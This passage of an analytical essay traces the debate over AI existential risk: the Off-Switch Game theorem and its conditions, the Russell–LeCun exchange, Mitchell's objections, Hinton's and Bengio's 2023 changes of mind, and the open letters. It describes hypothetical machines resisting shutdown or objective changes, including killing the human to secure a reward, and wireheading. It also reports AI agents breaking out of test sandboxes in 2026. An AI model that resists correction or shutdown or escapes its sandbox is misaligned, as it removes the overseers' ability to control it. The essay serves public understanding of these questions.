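The mathematical case for the remedy predates the book. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, models a robot that is considering an action and a human who can switch it off. The robot moves first. It can act without consulting the human, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the switch. The robot aims to do what is best for the human, but it doesn't know how good the action is.

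Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good (0.8) | If the action is bad (0.2) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for an informed human | +10 | 0 | 8 |

Waiting is worth twice as much as acting, because the human allows the good action and stops the bad one. The robot gains 4 by leaving the switch alone. In general, if *U* is the value of the action, the gain from waiting is the smaller of two amounts:

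gain = min{ E[*U* | *U* > 0] · P(*U* > 0), E[−*U* | *U* < 0] · P(*U* < 0) }

In this example, the two values are 8 and 4. The gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out well or badly. The human's choice to use the off switch or not gives the robot information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this finding to a standard result in decision theory, that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off on average.

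The theorem assumes that the human is rational, meaning that she knows whether the action is good for her and decides accordingly. Suppose instead that she makes the wrong choice a fraction *e* of the time, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 8 − 12*e*. If she is wrong more than a third of the time, this falls below 4 and the robot does better to bypass her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool alone and shouldn't offer the child a big red off switch. The human also has to know something the robot doesn't. If she knows only the same odds as the robot, she will see an average value of 4 and let the action go ahead, so the robot gains nothing by asking.

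The robot must also stay uncertain. Suppose it becomes 99 per cent sure that the action is worth +10, with a 1 per cent chance of −20. Acting at once is now worth 9.7 on average, and waiting for a human who never makes mistakes is worth 9.9. The gain from waiting has shrunk to 0.2, and it disappears if the human makes mistakes more than about one time in fifty. A robot that is completely certain has a reason to bypass any human who might err. Bypassing the human would be harmless if the robot's certainty were justified, but people want an off switch mainly for cases where the machine is confident and wrong. A robot that learns from human behaviour will also tend to become more certain as it learns. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), a later study in the same line of research, cites an article on this difficulty called "Problem of fully updated deference".

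Designers can't make the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be useless at choosing what to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this problem gets worse as the robot has more actions to choose from. They also acknowledged that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information in their game. With another source, a robot might disable the switch, find out for itself whether the action was good, and then decide. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the mathematics to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, on the grounds that the original assumptions about both were usually unrealistic. The robot's choice still depends on what it believes and how often the human is wrong, so the extension doesn't restore the guarantee.

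### From theorem to slogan

The off-switch paper quotes Russell's line that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead, from his 2016 article in *Scientific American*. He used it again in April 2017 in his TED talk *3 principles for creating safer AI* (Russell, 2017). He explained that a robot told to fetch coffee would consider how it might fail, realise that someone might switch it off, and disable its switch. According to a transcript on VoiceTube, he told the audience that if they remembered one thing, it should be the coffee line. One page with the talk showed about 1.47 million views.

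The slogan is easier to defend than the remedy. It requires only a machine that has a fixed objective, can foresee being switched off and can act to prevent it. The theorem shows that a different sort of machine could have a reason to leave the switch alone, but this depends on the conditions about human judgement and the machine's uncertainty. Russell asked his listeners to remember the problem, and the conditions on the remedy are much harder to fit into a talk.

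### The argument on Facebook

On 26 September 2019, two weeks before the book came out, the neuroscientist Tony Zador and LeCun (2019) argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. We expect the two to go together, they wrote, because our ancestors were often violent primates who used intelligence to gain status and reproduce. But in their view, intelligence no more creates a wish to dominate than horns do. Their examples were orangutans, which are clever but live mostly alone, and female Asian elephants, which cooperate without clear hierarchies. They argued that AI has no survival instinct unless someone builds one in, because it did not evolve by natural selection. Zador and LeCun also said that fear of a takeover distracted from AI weapons and lost jobs.

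LeCun posted the article on Facebook, and several well-known researchers argued about it in the comments. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the exchange. Russell replied with a toy model in which a robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee, a human has some small chance of switching it off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. If that chance is 1 per cent and the coffee is worth 1, the robot's expected reward is 0.99 if it leaves the human alone and 1 if it presses the button. The best plan is therefore to press it, even though the robot has no hatred or survival instinct. Russell called this "a simple mathematical observation".

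The toy model does counter the main argument of Zador and LeCun's article. They had shown that a clever machine need not want to rule anyone, but a machine can resist being switched off without wanting to rule. The model leaves open whether real machines would face the choice it describes. Zador objected that killing people is risky because they retaliate, and that an all-powerful robot would have countless other ways to protect itself, such as a force field around the switch. Russell answered that a robot nobody could switch off was one of the things he was trying to avoid.

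LeCun said he understood the argument but thought it applied only in "a fantasy world" where people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines yet stupid enough to give them terrible objectives without safeguards. He said that once the robot had delivered the coffee, it would no longer have a reason to protect itself. Designers could add safeguards to the objective and correct it when something went wrong, as societies do with laws. If that failed, people could attack the machine physically or build a second machine to stop it. LeCun was sure the second machine would win because "specialized machines always beat general ones".

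The point about the coffee is good, and it limits Russell's claim that any goal gives a machine a reason to resist being switched off. A machine with a short task has little reason to resist once the task is done, though it may still resist while working. LeCun's confidence in later corrections is harder to justify. Changing a machine's objective interferes with its present objective as much as switching it off does, so a capable machine that pursues a fixed objective has the same reason to prevent both. LeCun gave no argument for his rule about specialised machines.

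The two men also disagreed about Facebook. LeCun said the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had later dropped time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell said this proved his point, since competent people had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of users. LeCun thought the episode unremarkable, because the company had noticed the problem and fixed it. Both were right about what happened, but Facebook's engineers could change the objective because the software had no means of stopping them. The case is therefore poor evidence about a machine that could resist such a change.

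Yoshua Bengio, who acted as a kind of moderator, suggested that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem and Russell would not. Bengio liked Russell's idea of making machines uncertain, and thought it was "not too early to start thinking about these issues", although he didn't expect such machines soon. He was much more worried in 2023. LeCun ended by listing what he thought they agreed on, including that nobody can predict every effect of an objective and that objectives must therefore be changeable. He still saw little risk of anyone accidentally building a dangerous machine whose objective could not be changed.

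LeCun also argued that no AI system of the time was autonomous, and that nobody had a good design for one. That was fair in 2019 but is out of date now that companies sell AI agents that work towards a goal for long periods. The thread probably persuaded few of its participants. *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, a later post on the Alignment Forum, expressed doubt that anyone had significantly changed their mind, and concern that reading the thread would confuse newcomers.

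### Would a superintelligence have common sense?

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who had just published her own book on AI, criticized a different part of Russell's case. He had imagined a superintelligent climate system that is told to restore carbon dioxide to its preindustrial level and decides to reduce the human population to zero. In *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’*, first published in the *New York Times*, Mitchell (2019) replied that this machine is supposed to surpass people at everything, including "general wisdom and social skills", yet lacks the common sense to see that nobody wanted this.

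In Mitchell's view, human intelligence can't be separated from emotions, desires and a sense of self. She thought a generally intelligent machine would develop its objectives by living among people, and its common sense and values would temper how it pursued them. She also doubted that it could keep a computer's speed and precision. She drew on the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who thought that a thinking computer might not be able to add fast, since we can't use our own neurons to add up a grocery bill. But we can use a calculator, and presumably the computer could too. Mitchell admitted that she couldn't prove any of this. She developed the argument in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), where she wrote that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the idea of a purely rational intelligence.

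Russell's article answers a similar objection from the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Russell argues that knowing what people want doesn't make a machine want it too, which is the same point Bostrom's paperclip machine illustrates. He wrote that making a self-driving car a better driver won't make it refuse to go to addresses divisible by 17. In the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, a commenter granted Mitchell that advanced AI might well have emotions and common sense, but observed that sociopaths have them too.

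When Russell and Mitchell debated in February 2021, they disagreed partly about what "intelligent" means. According to *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, Russell used the word for systems that can steer the future towards many different goals, while Mitchell kept it for systems that also understand what people mean and act on it. By her definition, the climate machine isn't intelligent, but it could still be powerful. She also makes the stronger claim that nobody could build such a powerful machine with so little sense. Towards Data Science's *Existential risk from AI* reports that she expects AI to be "socialized" because people will build it to be useful to them, though she concedes that a system might reach its goals in dangerous ways its programmers never anticipated.

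Mitchell was right that the climate example leaves out a machine's ability to understand what people mean. Current language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing and usually understand what a request means beyond its literal words, so few would misread a request about carbon dioxide the way Russell's machine does. But understanding people has not made the models reliably well behaved, as the break-ins of 2026 showed. In 2019 Mitchell also expected general intelligence to take "many decades, if not centuries", but AI has since advanced much faster than that estimate would suggest.

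### The audience and the research

Most newspaper reviewers liked *Human Compatible*. The *Guardian* called it the most important book on AI that year, while the reviewer for *The Times* found its technical parts too difficult and its philosophical parts too easy. In *Nature*, the ethicist David Leslie was not convinced that a "second intelligent species" would ever arrive. Dihal praised the writing but thought too many people were already writing about superintelligence instead of unjust algorithms. She considered war or climate catastrophe a greater danger within our children's lifetime.

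Dihal and Alexander both picked out a passage that Russell had quoted from Alexander's blog. In it, Alexander jokes that sceptics and believers both want "a couple of bright people" to start on the problem and neither wants to panic. In his review of the book, Alexander said he couldn't have put it better himself. Dihal agreed too, but wanted the emphasis on how few people that should be. So readers could agree with the book that somebody should study the problem and still disagree as much as before about how much it mattered.

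In 2021 Russell gave the Reith Lectures, the BBC's main annual lecture series. He was the first computer scientist chosen to do so, according to *Stuart Russell* (2021), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI), which he founded at Berkeley. He spoke in Newcastle, Edinburgh, Manchester and London, and the BBC broadcast the lectures on Radio 4 and the World Service. In the last lecture, summarised in BBC Radio 4's *AI* (2021), he presented his new model to a general audience. He saw similar ideas in menus, market research and democracy, which all exist because somebody doesn't know what other people want. The summary describes machines "willing to be switched off" but omits the theorem's conditions.

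The off-switch paper's effect on research is easier to see than the book's. Other researchers had extended the paper's game by 2017, two years before *Human Compatible* appeared, and new versions were still appearing in 2024. The book and lectures brought that work to people who would never read the mathematics, and researchers later tested an excerpt of Russell's writing on AI experts. Russell's route into policy is harder to credit to the book, because he had been a leading figure in the field for over thirty years when he became a senior adviser to the *International AI Safety Report*.

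## Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio change their minds (2023)

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for their work on deep learning. In the spring of 2023, Hinton and Bengio began warning that people could lose control of AI. That May, they both signed a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction from AI. LeCun had watched the same systems improve but saw no reason to change his mind.

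### Hinton leaves Google

On 1 May 2023, the *New York Times* reported that Hinton, then 75, had left Google after ten years. Many people took his departure as a protest against the company, which Hinton spent much of the week denying. According to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023), he wrote on Twitter that he had left so he could discuss AI's dangers without worrying about the effect on Google. He also told Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*, that technical work was getting harder at his age and that his praise for Google would be more credible once he no longer worked there. Taylor (2023), in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ warns of ‘nightmare scenario’*, reported that Hinton regretted his life's work. But Hinton told Lazarus "I don't really have regrets", explaining that the risks had seemed distant and uncertain when he chose that work.

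Hinton's fear came from a new comparison between computers and brains. A neural network holds what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Thousands of identical copies can each study different material and then combine the changes to their weights. Hinton told the BBC it was as if 10,000 people automatically knew whatever any one of them had learned. People can't do this because every brain has different connections. They have to teach one another through language. Bengio put the rate of speech at 39 bits per second in an essay that August, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. At that rate, reading out a trillion 16-bit weights would take about 13,000 years.

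Hinton said that copies of a model share their knowledge "instantly", which overstates how chatbots worked in 2023. Copies pool what they learn during training, but the ones people chatted with did not learn from one another's conversations as they happened.

Language models had also done more than Hinton expected. He told Lazarus he was shocked when Google's PaLM model could explain why a joke was funny. Two days after the news of his departure, he told a conference, which Brown describes in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, that models like GPT-4 know a thousand times as much as a person, with far fewer connections than a brain has. For most of his career he had assumed that brains were better at learning than his networks, but now he suspected that the networks were better. The evidence was incomplete, since the models had also read far more than any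 person could. In 2015 Ng had drawn the opposite conclusion from a similar imbalance in translation programs.

Hinton had thought machines would outthink people in 30 to 50 years. In a *Guardian* interview that Technology Times reprinted, he cut this to 5 to 20 years, though he wouldn't rule out one year or a hundred. He urged readers of the *New York Times* to compare the AI of 2023 with the AI of five years earlier: "Take the difference and propagate it forwards. That's scary" (quoted in The Daily Star's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google*). This assumes progress continues at the same rate. Hinton admitted it might not, since the models had already used up the text on the web, but progress hasn't slowed since.

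Hinton had changed his mind much less about whether people could control a smarter machine. In Khatchadourian's 2015 profile of Bostrom, he already said that less intelligent things had a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones, with the exception of a baby controlling its mother. He repeated both the point and the exception to Lazarus in 2023. He had mostly changed his estimate of when such machines would arrive, since in 2015 he had not expected them before 2070.

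Hinton relied on instrumental convergence to explain why a smarter machine would be dangerous. In his example, a baby in a highchair drops its spoon, watches its mother pick it up and drops it again, because a baby that controls its mother gets more of what it wants. Hinton expected people to let AI systems set their own subgoals, because that makes the systems more efficient, and the systems to learn quickly that control is useful.

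He also argued from evolution that if several AGIs existed and one made more copies of itself than the others, it would replace them, whether or not it was kind to people. This partly answers Zador and LeCun, who had argued that AI has no survival instinct because it did not evolve. But the argument holds only if the systems can copy themselves and nobody stops them. When Lazarus asked why people couldn't just unplug a dangerous AI, Hinton answered with a joke from *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Brown reports a better answer from the conference, that a machine that had read all of Machiavelli could get people to act on its behalf.

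### Bengio's argument

Bengio set out his argument in writing. In May 2023 he posted *How Rogue AIs may Arise* on his website. He defined a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity, and argued in five steps that one is possible:

1. Brains are biological machines, so a machine can have human-level intelligence.
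2. A computer that learned as well as a person would overtake people, because it could copy itself, pool what the copies learned and read far more.
3. Engineers already know how to train systems to pursue goals, so they could build a superintelligence that pursues goals on its own.
4. Such a system could do catastrophic harm unless its goals reliably protected people.
5. Nobody knows how to guarantee that they would, so someone could build a potentially rogue AI as soon as the principles of superintelligence are known.

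As Bengio acknowledges, the fourth step is nearly true by definition. The conclusion is only that someone *could* build such a system. He accepts that this doesn't mean anyone will, and spends much of the essay on how it might happen.

The simplest way for a rogue AI to arise is for someone to build one on purpose. If the method became public, one person who wanted to kill millions could build a rogue AI and tell it to do so. Bostrom and Russell had mainly worried about machines whose makers meant well. Aligning the AI with its user's aims would not help in this case, because an AI that faithfully did what this user wanted would be the most dangerous kind.

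People could also lose control of AI by accident, if armies and companies gave their systems more freedom to beat their rivals and the systems then adopted harmful subgoals. Bengio also worried about "wireheading", a term from experiments in which an animal keeps pressing a lever that stimulates pleasure in its brain until it starves. An AI that found a way to give itself rewards might pursue little except more of them. He compared the problem of harmful AI goals to that of corporations. Society wants useful products but tells companies to maximise profit within the law, and large companies then lobby to change the law. People still have some power over corporations, partly because corporations need staff, but Bengio asked readers to imagine a smarter corporation that needed no staff.

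That June, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he divided the risk into four probabilities that experts could estimate separately:

risk = *a* × [1 − (1 − *b*)(1 − *c*)] × (1 − *d*)

Here *a* is the chance that within ten years people will know how to build a superhuman AI that a midsize company can afford. If they do, *b* is the chance that someone deliberately gives it a catastrophic goal, and *c* is the chance that someone makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned. The last term, *d*, is the chance that existing defences then prevent a catastrophe. All four assume no major new regulation.

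If *a*, *b* and *c* are each 50 per cent and *d* is 80 per cent, the risk is 7.5 per cent. Lowering *d* to 50 per cent raises the risk to about 19 per cent. The formula treats *b* and *c* as independent, which probably makes the result somewhat too high, because people careless enough to allow one would probably allow the other too.

Bengio wanted governments to ban AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 from acting autonomously. He also proposed reducing inequality, expanding mental health care and ending war, so that fewer people would want to cause a catastrophe. Those changes would almost certainly take longer than the 5 to 20 years in which he expected superhuman AI.

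### What changed Bengio's mind

Bengio had known the arguments for years. In his August essay, he wrote that he had read *Human Compatible* before it was published and understood Russell's case intellectually, but carried on as before. Human-level AI seemed decades or centuries away, and the systems in his lab were too incompetent to feel like a threat. When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, he looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two it had impressed him. GPT-4 then reasoned noticeably better, and he thought the improvement probably came just from more computing power and better or more data.

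Bengio said that Russell's book made him more aware of the risk, but that ChatGPT and GPT-4 changed his mind. He then read more about AI safety, concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable, and cited the book in his own essay on rogue AIs, so it may have influenced him several years late. People can be wrong about why they changed their minds, and Bengio acknowledged that he probably had biases. He also wrote about his fears for his grandchild, who was 20 months old.

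The press simplified Bengio's story, as it had Hinton's. The BBC ran a headline saying that he felt "lost" over his life's work, but Bengio wrote that he had never said so.

### Does a reversal persuade people?

A researcher's public change of mind can be good evidence because it is unpleasant. Bengio told TIME it was like learning that you had been building a bomb when you thought you had been acting well all your life. Continuing to believe in his work would have been easier, so readers could infer that something substantial had changed his mind.

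Hinton also had a record of being right when others were wrong. On WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, the *New Yorker* writer Joshua Rothman said that Hinton had believed in neural networks when nobody thought they would work. That record is a good reason to trust him about what neural networks can learn, but a weaker one to trust him about whether they will seek power. But many readers had never heard of him, and Paul Taylor observed in *T for Transformer* that headline writers had to fit in an explanation of who he was.

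The two reversals are not independent evidence, because Bengio drew on a talk Hinton gave in Cambridge that May and thanked him for comments on the essay about rogue AIs. Anyone counting the researchers who changed their minds should also count those who saw the same evidence and kept their old view, including LeCun.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether a warning about AI is more persuasive when it comes from someone who used to disagree. Researchers could give two groups the same essay and tell only one group that the author had changed sides. The closest evidence so far is a public debate with a vote before and after, which is much weaker than an experiment.

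### The Munk Debate

In a debate in Toronto on 22 June 2023, Bengio and Max Tegmark argued that AI research and development poses an existential threat, while LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued that it does not. In *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, von Wendt (2023) summarised what each speaker said and openly sided with Bengio and Tegmark.

LeCun and Mitchell held their view for different reasons. Mitchell thought AI would remain below human level for a long time, which makes *a* in Bengio's formula very small. LeCun thought superhuman AI was possible, but that nobody would be foolish enough to build it unsafely, and that good people would have better AI than criminals. That makes *c* low and *d* high. He thought extinction by AI was about as likely as extinction by asteroid, while Tegmark put the risk above 10 per cent.

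Bengio told the audience that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had changed his mind. In his summary, von Wendt at first wrote that Bengio had given a 10 to 50 per cent chance of catastrophe. Bengio corrected this in the comments. The figure was for superhuman AI, and it came from a show of hands at a research workshop.

| Audience vote | AI is an existential threat | It is not |
|---|---|---|
| Before the debate | 67% | 33% |
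| After, as first announced | 61% | 39% |
| After, as later corrected | 64% | 36% |

At the start, 92 per cent of the audience said they were willing to change their minds. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a 3-point swing and a win for LeCun and Mitchell. But the voting system failed at the end of the evening, so people voted by email afterwards, and it isn't known how many did. If 57 per cent of those who first voted yes and 65 per cent of those who first voted no had voted again, the result would have been 64 to 36 even if nobody had changed their mind. The email vote could also have understated the swing. Von Wendt counted a show of hands among the people visible behind the stage and got almost a tie.

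The audience's vote changed by a net 3 points. Munk Debates said in a notice that only 3 per cent of the audience changed their opinions, but many more people could have switched in both directions. Bengio's change of mind produced no visible movement towards his side. However, two thirds of the audience agreed with him before he spoke, and one of his opponents had won the same Turing Award.

### LeCun's replies since 2023

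A week before the debate, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) quoted LeCun calling the existential threat "preposterously ridiculous". In May 2024 a researcher leaving OpenAI wrote about the urgent need to control AI much smarter than people. Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research* reports LeCun's reply that the field first needed "a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat". That October he told the *Wall Street Journal* that the supposed threat to humanity was "complete B.S.", according to TechSpot.

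LeCun likes the comparison with cats because a cat has a mental model of its surroundings, which he thinks language models lack. Bengio had already answered this kind of argument in his FAQ. He wrote that an AI could be dangerous without being better than us at everything, just as a virus can be dangerous without being intelligent.

LeCun later left Meta and founded AMI Labs. In October 2026 he told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he was still not worried. The Korean news site iNews24 (2026) reported similar remarks in Seoul that month. He called an AI takeover science fiction and said that, outside mathematics and software, current AI only reproduces what people already know. He also said AI would improve gradually in many fields, so no all-powerful system could suddenly appear. He has a commercial interest, as do the people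 he criticises, since he was arguing that AI needs a new kind of system that understands the physical world.

Software is a large exception, because an AI that is good at software can break into computers, as some did in 2026. LeCun blamed those incidents on leaky sandboxes, the closed environments in which companies test AI, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*. Hinton cited the break-in at the AI company Hugging Face as an example of science fiction coming true. Both can be right, since the agents may have found a hole in the sandbox. If so, better engineering would help, but only if the engineers found such holes before the agents did.

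LeCun's point about gradual progress is stronger. Bengio wrote in his FAQ that he worried most about a single discovery putting one system far ahead of the rest, and that slower growth would give society a chance to adapt.

### Hinton's number and his remedies

Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his early work on neural networks. The prize made him more famous but provided no new evidence about the danger of AI.

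His estimate of that danger has varied. In May 2023 Lazarus pressed him for the chance that AI could wipe out billions of people. Hinton said that someone with two alternatives and very little understanding should say 50 per cent. This was hardly an estimate, since the same reasoning with three alternatives would give a third. Later that year he put the chance of catastrophe at about 10 per cent. In 2024 he raised it, and in October 2026 he gave 10 to 20 per cent for human extinction within the next few decades, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (2026). Whether his fear seems to have grown or shrunk depends on which of the 2023 figures we start from.

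Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, complained in September 2026 that Hinton's number was based on neither science nor research. Hinton replied that he wasn't predicting anything and only wanted people to see that the risk was serious. He said nobody would get into a car with a 10 per cent chance of overturning. Huang was right that Hinton had not calculated the number, and the comparison still depends on it, because people do get into cars with a one-in-a-million chance of overturning.

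In 2023 Hinton told the conference that he wished he had a simple solution, and he told Lazarus that there was no chance of a pause because China would not stop. By August 2025 he was proposing that developers give AI something like a mother's concern for her child, as Shein (2025) reports in *Godfather of AI Proposes Maternal Programming Amid Dire Warnings for Humanity*. This made a design goal of his one example of the weak controlling the strong, a baby and its mother. But in 2023 he had pointed out that mothers are wired to care about their babies and are not that much more intelligent than them. Developers would still have to solve the alignment problem to put this concern into a machine.

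His latest proposal is more practical. In an interview summarised in 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), he said that developers should have to prove an advanced AI is safe before releasing it, as drug companies do with medicines. He thought there might be only one or two years left to prepare, but did not want AI development to stop. Regulators would still need tests that a deceptive system couldn't pass, and Bostrom had described the difficulty of devising them.

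Hinton also thinks about what his audience will accept. He told the *Guardian* that anyone who talks about moral duties to AI will lose their listeners, and that he was willing to be selfish and side with humans. In November 2026 he warned of an AI "Chernobyl" and said he was pleased that Anthropic was warning people about its own technology (Kennedy, 2026, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*).

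### Scientist AI and the International AI Safety Report

In his essay on rogue AIs, Bengio wrote that the safest AI he could imagine would have no agency, "only a scientific understanding of the world". In 2025 he and his colleagues developed this idea into his main technical remedy, a proposal called Scientist AI, and he founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to work on it. One part of the system would generate theories that explain the data, and another would use them to answer questions. Both would account for uncertainty. The system would have no goals of its own, so it should not resist being switched off. It could also check other AI systems by estimating how likely a proposed action was to cause harm and blocking the action if the risk was too high.

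Russell wanted machines to be uncertain about their goals, whereas Bengio would prefer machines without goals. One worry, which Bostrom raised earlier in his reply to Etzioni, is that even a system built only to answer questions might contain something like an agent. Bengio raised another in his own essay, where he pointed out that Auto-GPT had already turned a language model into an agent and that competition would favour more autonomous systems. Companies now sell such agents, so a safe system without agency would have to compete with them or be used to supervise them.

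Bengio also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, which the British government commissioned after its AI summit in November 2023. According to Nature's *It keeps me awake at night*, his advisory panel includes representatives from 30 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations. He could argue for his own view in his essays, but the report also has to describe how experts disagree. Some critics still think he concentrates on the wrong dangers. Futurism quoted one who complained that Bengio had talked about future deception by AI without mentioning the fake videos already affecting public debate.

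Within days of leaving Google, Hinton said that Bernie Sanders, Chuck Schumer and the White House all wanted to talk to him. Bengio testified to the US Senate that summer. Bengio also gained a lasting official role as chair of the report, but it is hard to find an official who cited his essays or Hinton's interviews as the reason for a decision. On 16 September 2026, Hinton spoke at a briefing for senators at the Capitol (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). He said afterwards that the briefing had made him slightly more optimistic, but that the senators who came were already more worried about AI than the rest of Congress.

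## The open letters since 2023 and the charge that they distract

Bengio signed three public appeals about advanced AI between March 2023 and October 2025. The first asked AI companies to pause some of their work for six months. Hinton also signed the second, a single sentence about extinction, and the third, which called for a ban on superintelligence until people know how to control it. Within days of the first letter, critics objected that such warnings drew attention away from the people AI was already harming.

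### Three texts

| | Pause letter | Extinction statement | Superintelligence statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | March 2023 | 30 May 2023 | 22 October 2025 |
| Organiser | Future of Life Institute | Center for AI Safety | Future of Life Institute |
| Length | Nearly 600 words | 22 words | 30 words |
| Demand | No training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Treat the risk of extinction as a global priority | No superintelligence until it is safe and the public wants it |
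| Signatories at launch | More than 1,100 | More than 350 | More than 800 |

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asks whether we should "risk loss of control of our civilization", let machines flood the media with propaganda, and let them take over all the jobs. It called on every AI lab to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't act quickly. During the pause, the labs and outside experts would agree on rules to make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also lists policies including audits, legal liability and watermarks on synthetic media. Its references include *Superintelligence* and *Human Compatible*.

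Fortune (2023) reported that the first signatories included Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. Some early names were false, because people had maliciously added them before the organisers were ready to publish. The Future of Life Institute (2023) admitted this in its FAQ, along with the fact that not every signatory agreed with the letter "a hundred percent".

Such a detailed letter gave people plenty to disagree with. Eliezer Yudkowsky thought six months was far too short and wanted an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported a complaint from Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethical scientist at the AI company Hugging Face (not Melanie Mitchell, who debated Bengio), that nobody could tell what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. The demand was at least specific enough for everyone to see whether the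 labs had met it, and no leading company paused.

Two months later, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. The signatories wanted the world to treat extinction from AI as "a global priority", like pandemics and nuclear war. In a preamble more than twice as long as the statement, as DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) pointed out, the organisers explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. They hoped to create "common knowledge", so that worried experts would know how many others shared their concern.

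The short statement drew signatures from people who would probably never have agreed on a longer one. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic alongside Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Norvig, as well as professors who study pandemics and climate change. No leader of Meta signed. The centre checked signatures by email or personal contact, so it avoided the pause letter's problem with false names.

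But the sentence leaves out how AI might cause extinction, how likely that is, when it might happen and what anyone should do about it. It doesn't mention loss of control, so someone who feared only that terrorists would use AI to design a virus could sign it. So could a chief executive who had no intention of slowing down. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), argued that if the signatories thought current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should shut down their data centres at once. An executive could reply without contradiction that the danger lay further off, or that rivals would carry on regardless, and the sentence doesn't show which of these its signatories believed.

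The Future of Life Institute's short *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) reported more than 800 signatories at launch. Members of the public could also sign, and the institute's website has since shown a total of 134,015 signatories.

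These signatories had less in common politically than those of 2023. The institute's launch announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026; the institute's website now dates it to the year after the launch), names Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, Prince Harry, evangelical leaders and a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. It names none of the three company heads who had signed the extinction statement. They could sign that statement without changing their plans because it was about priorities, but the call for a prohibition would have required at least some of them to stop what they were doing.

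The statement demanded a prohibition on superintelligence, but its short text left supporters room to disagree about what they had signed. In the announcement, Max Tegmark said that experts wanted to "ban" superintelligence, while Russell said that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". The statement's preamble describes superintelligence as outperforming all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, but the announcement says "most". A government enforcing the prohibition would need to know which definition to use, since a system could meet the looser definition years earlier. It would also need to decide when scientists agreed and how much public support was enough. Pollsters later put the statement's wording to the public, and in July 2026 employees of AI companies issued their own open letter.

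### From the letters to official speeches

Within days of the pause letter's release, the reporter Peter Doocy asked the president's press secretary how serious the danger was and cited Yudkowsky's complaint that the letter understated it, according to Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development*. Fox News also reported that at another briefing, after the extinction statement came out, the National Security Council spokesman John Kirby said that the government took the issue "extremely seriously". The questions show that the warnings had interested the press corps, but the answers committed the government to very little.

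Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, was already discussing the danger before the extinction statement appeared. On 24 May 2023, he met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. Their joint statement listed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats" (quoted in UKTN, 2023). The extinction statement, which all three executives signed, came out six days later. It therefore can't have introduced Sunak to the idea, and the executives may have persuaded him more in person than through anything they signed.

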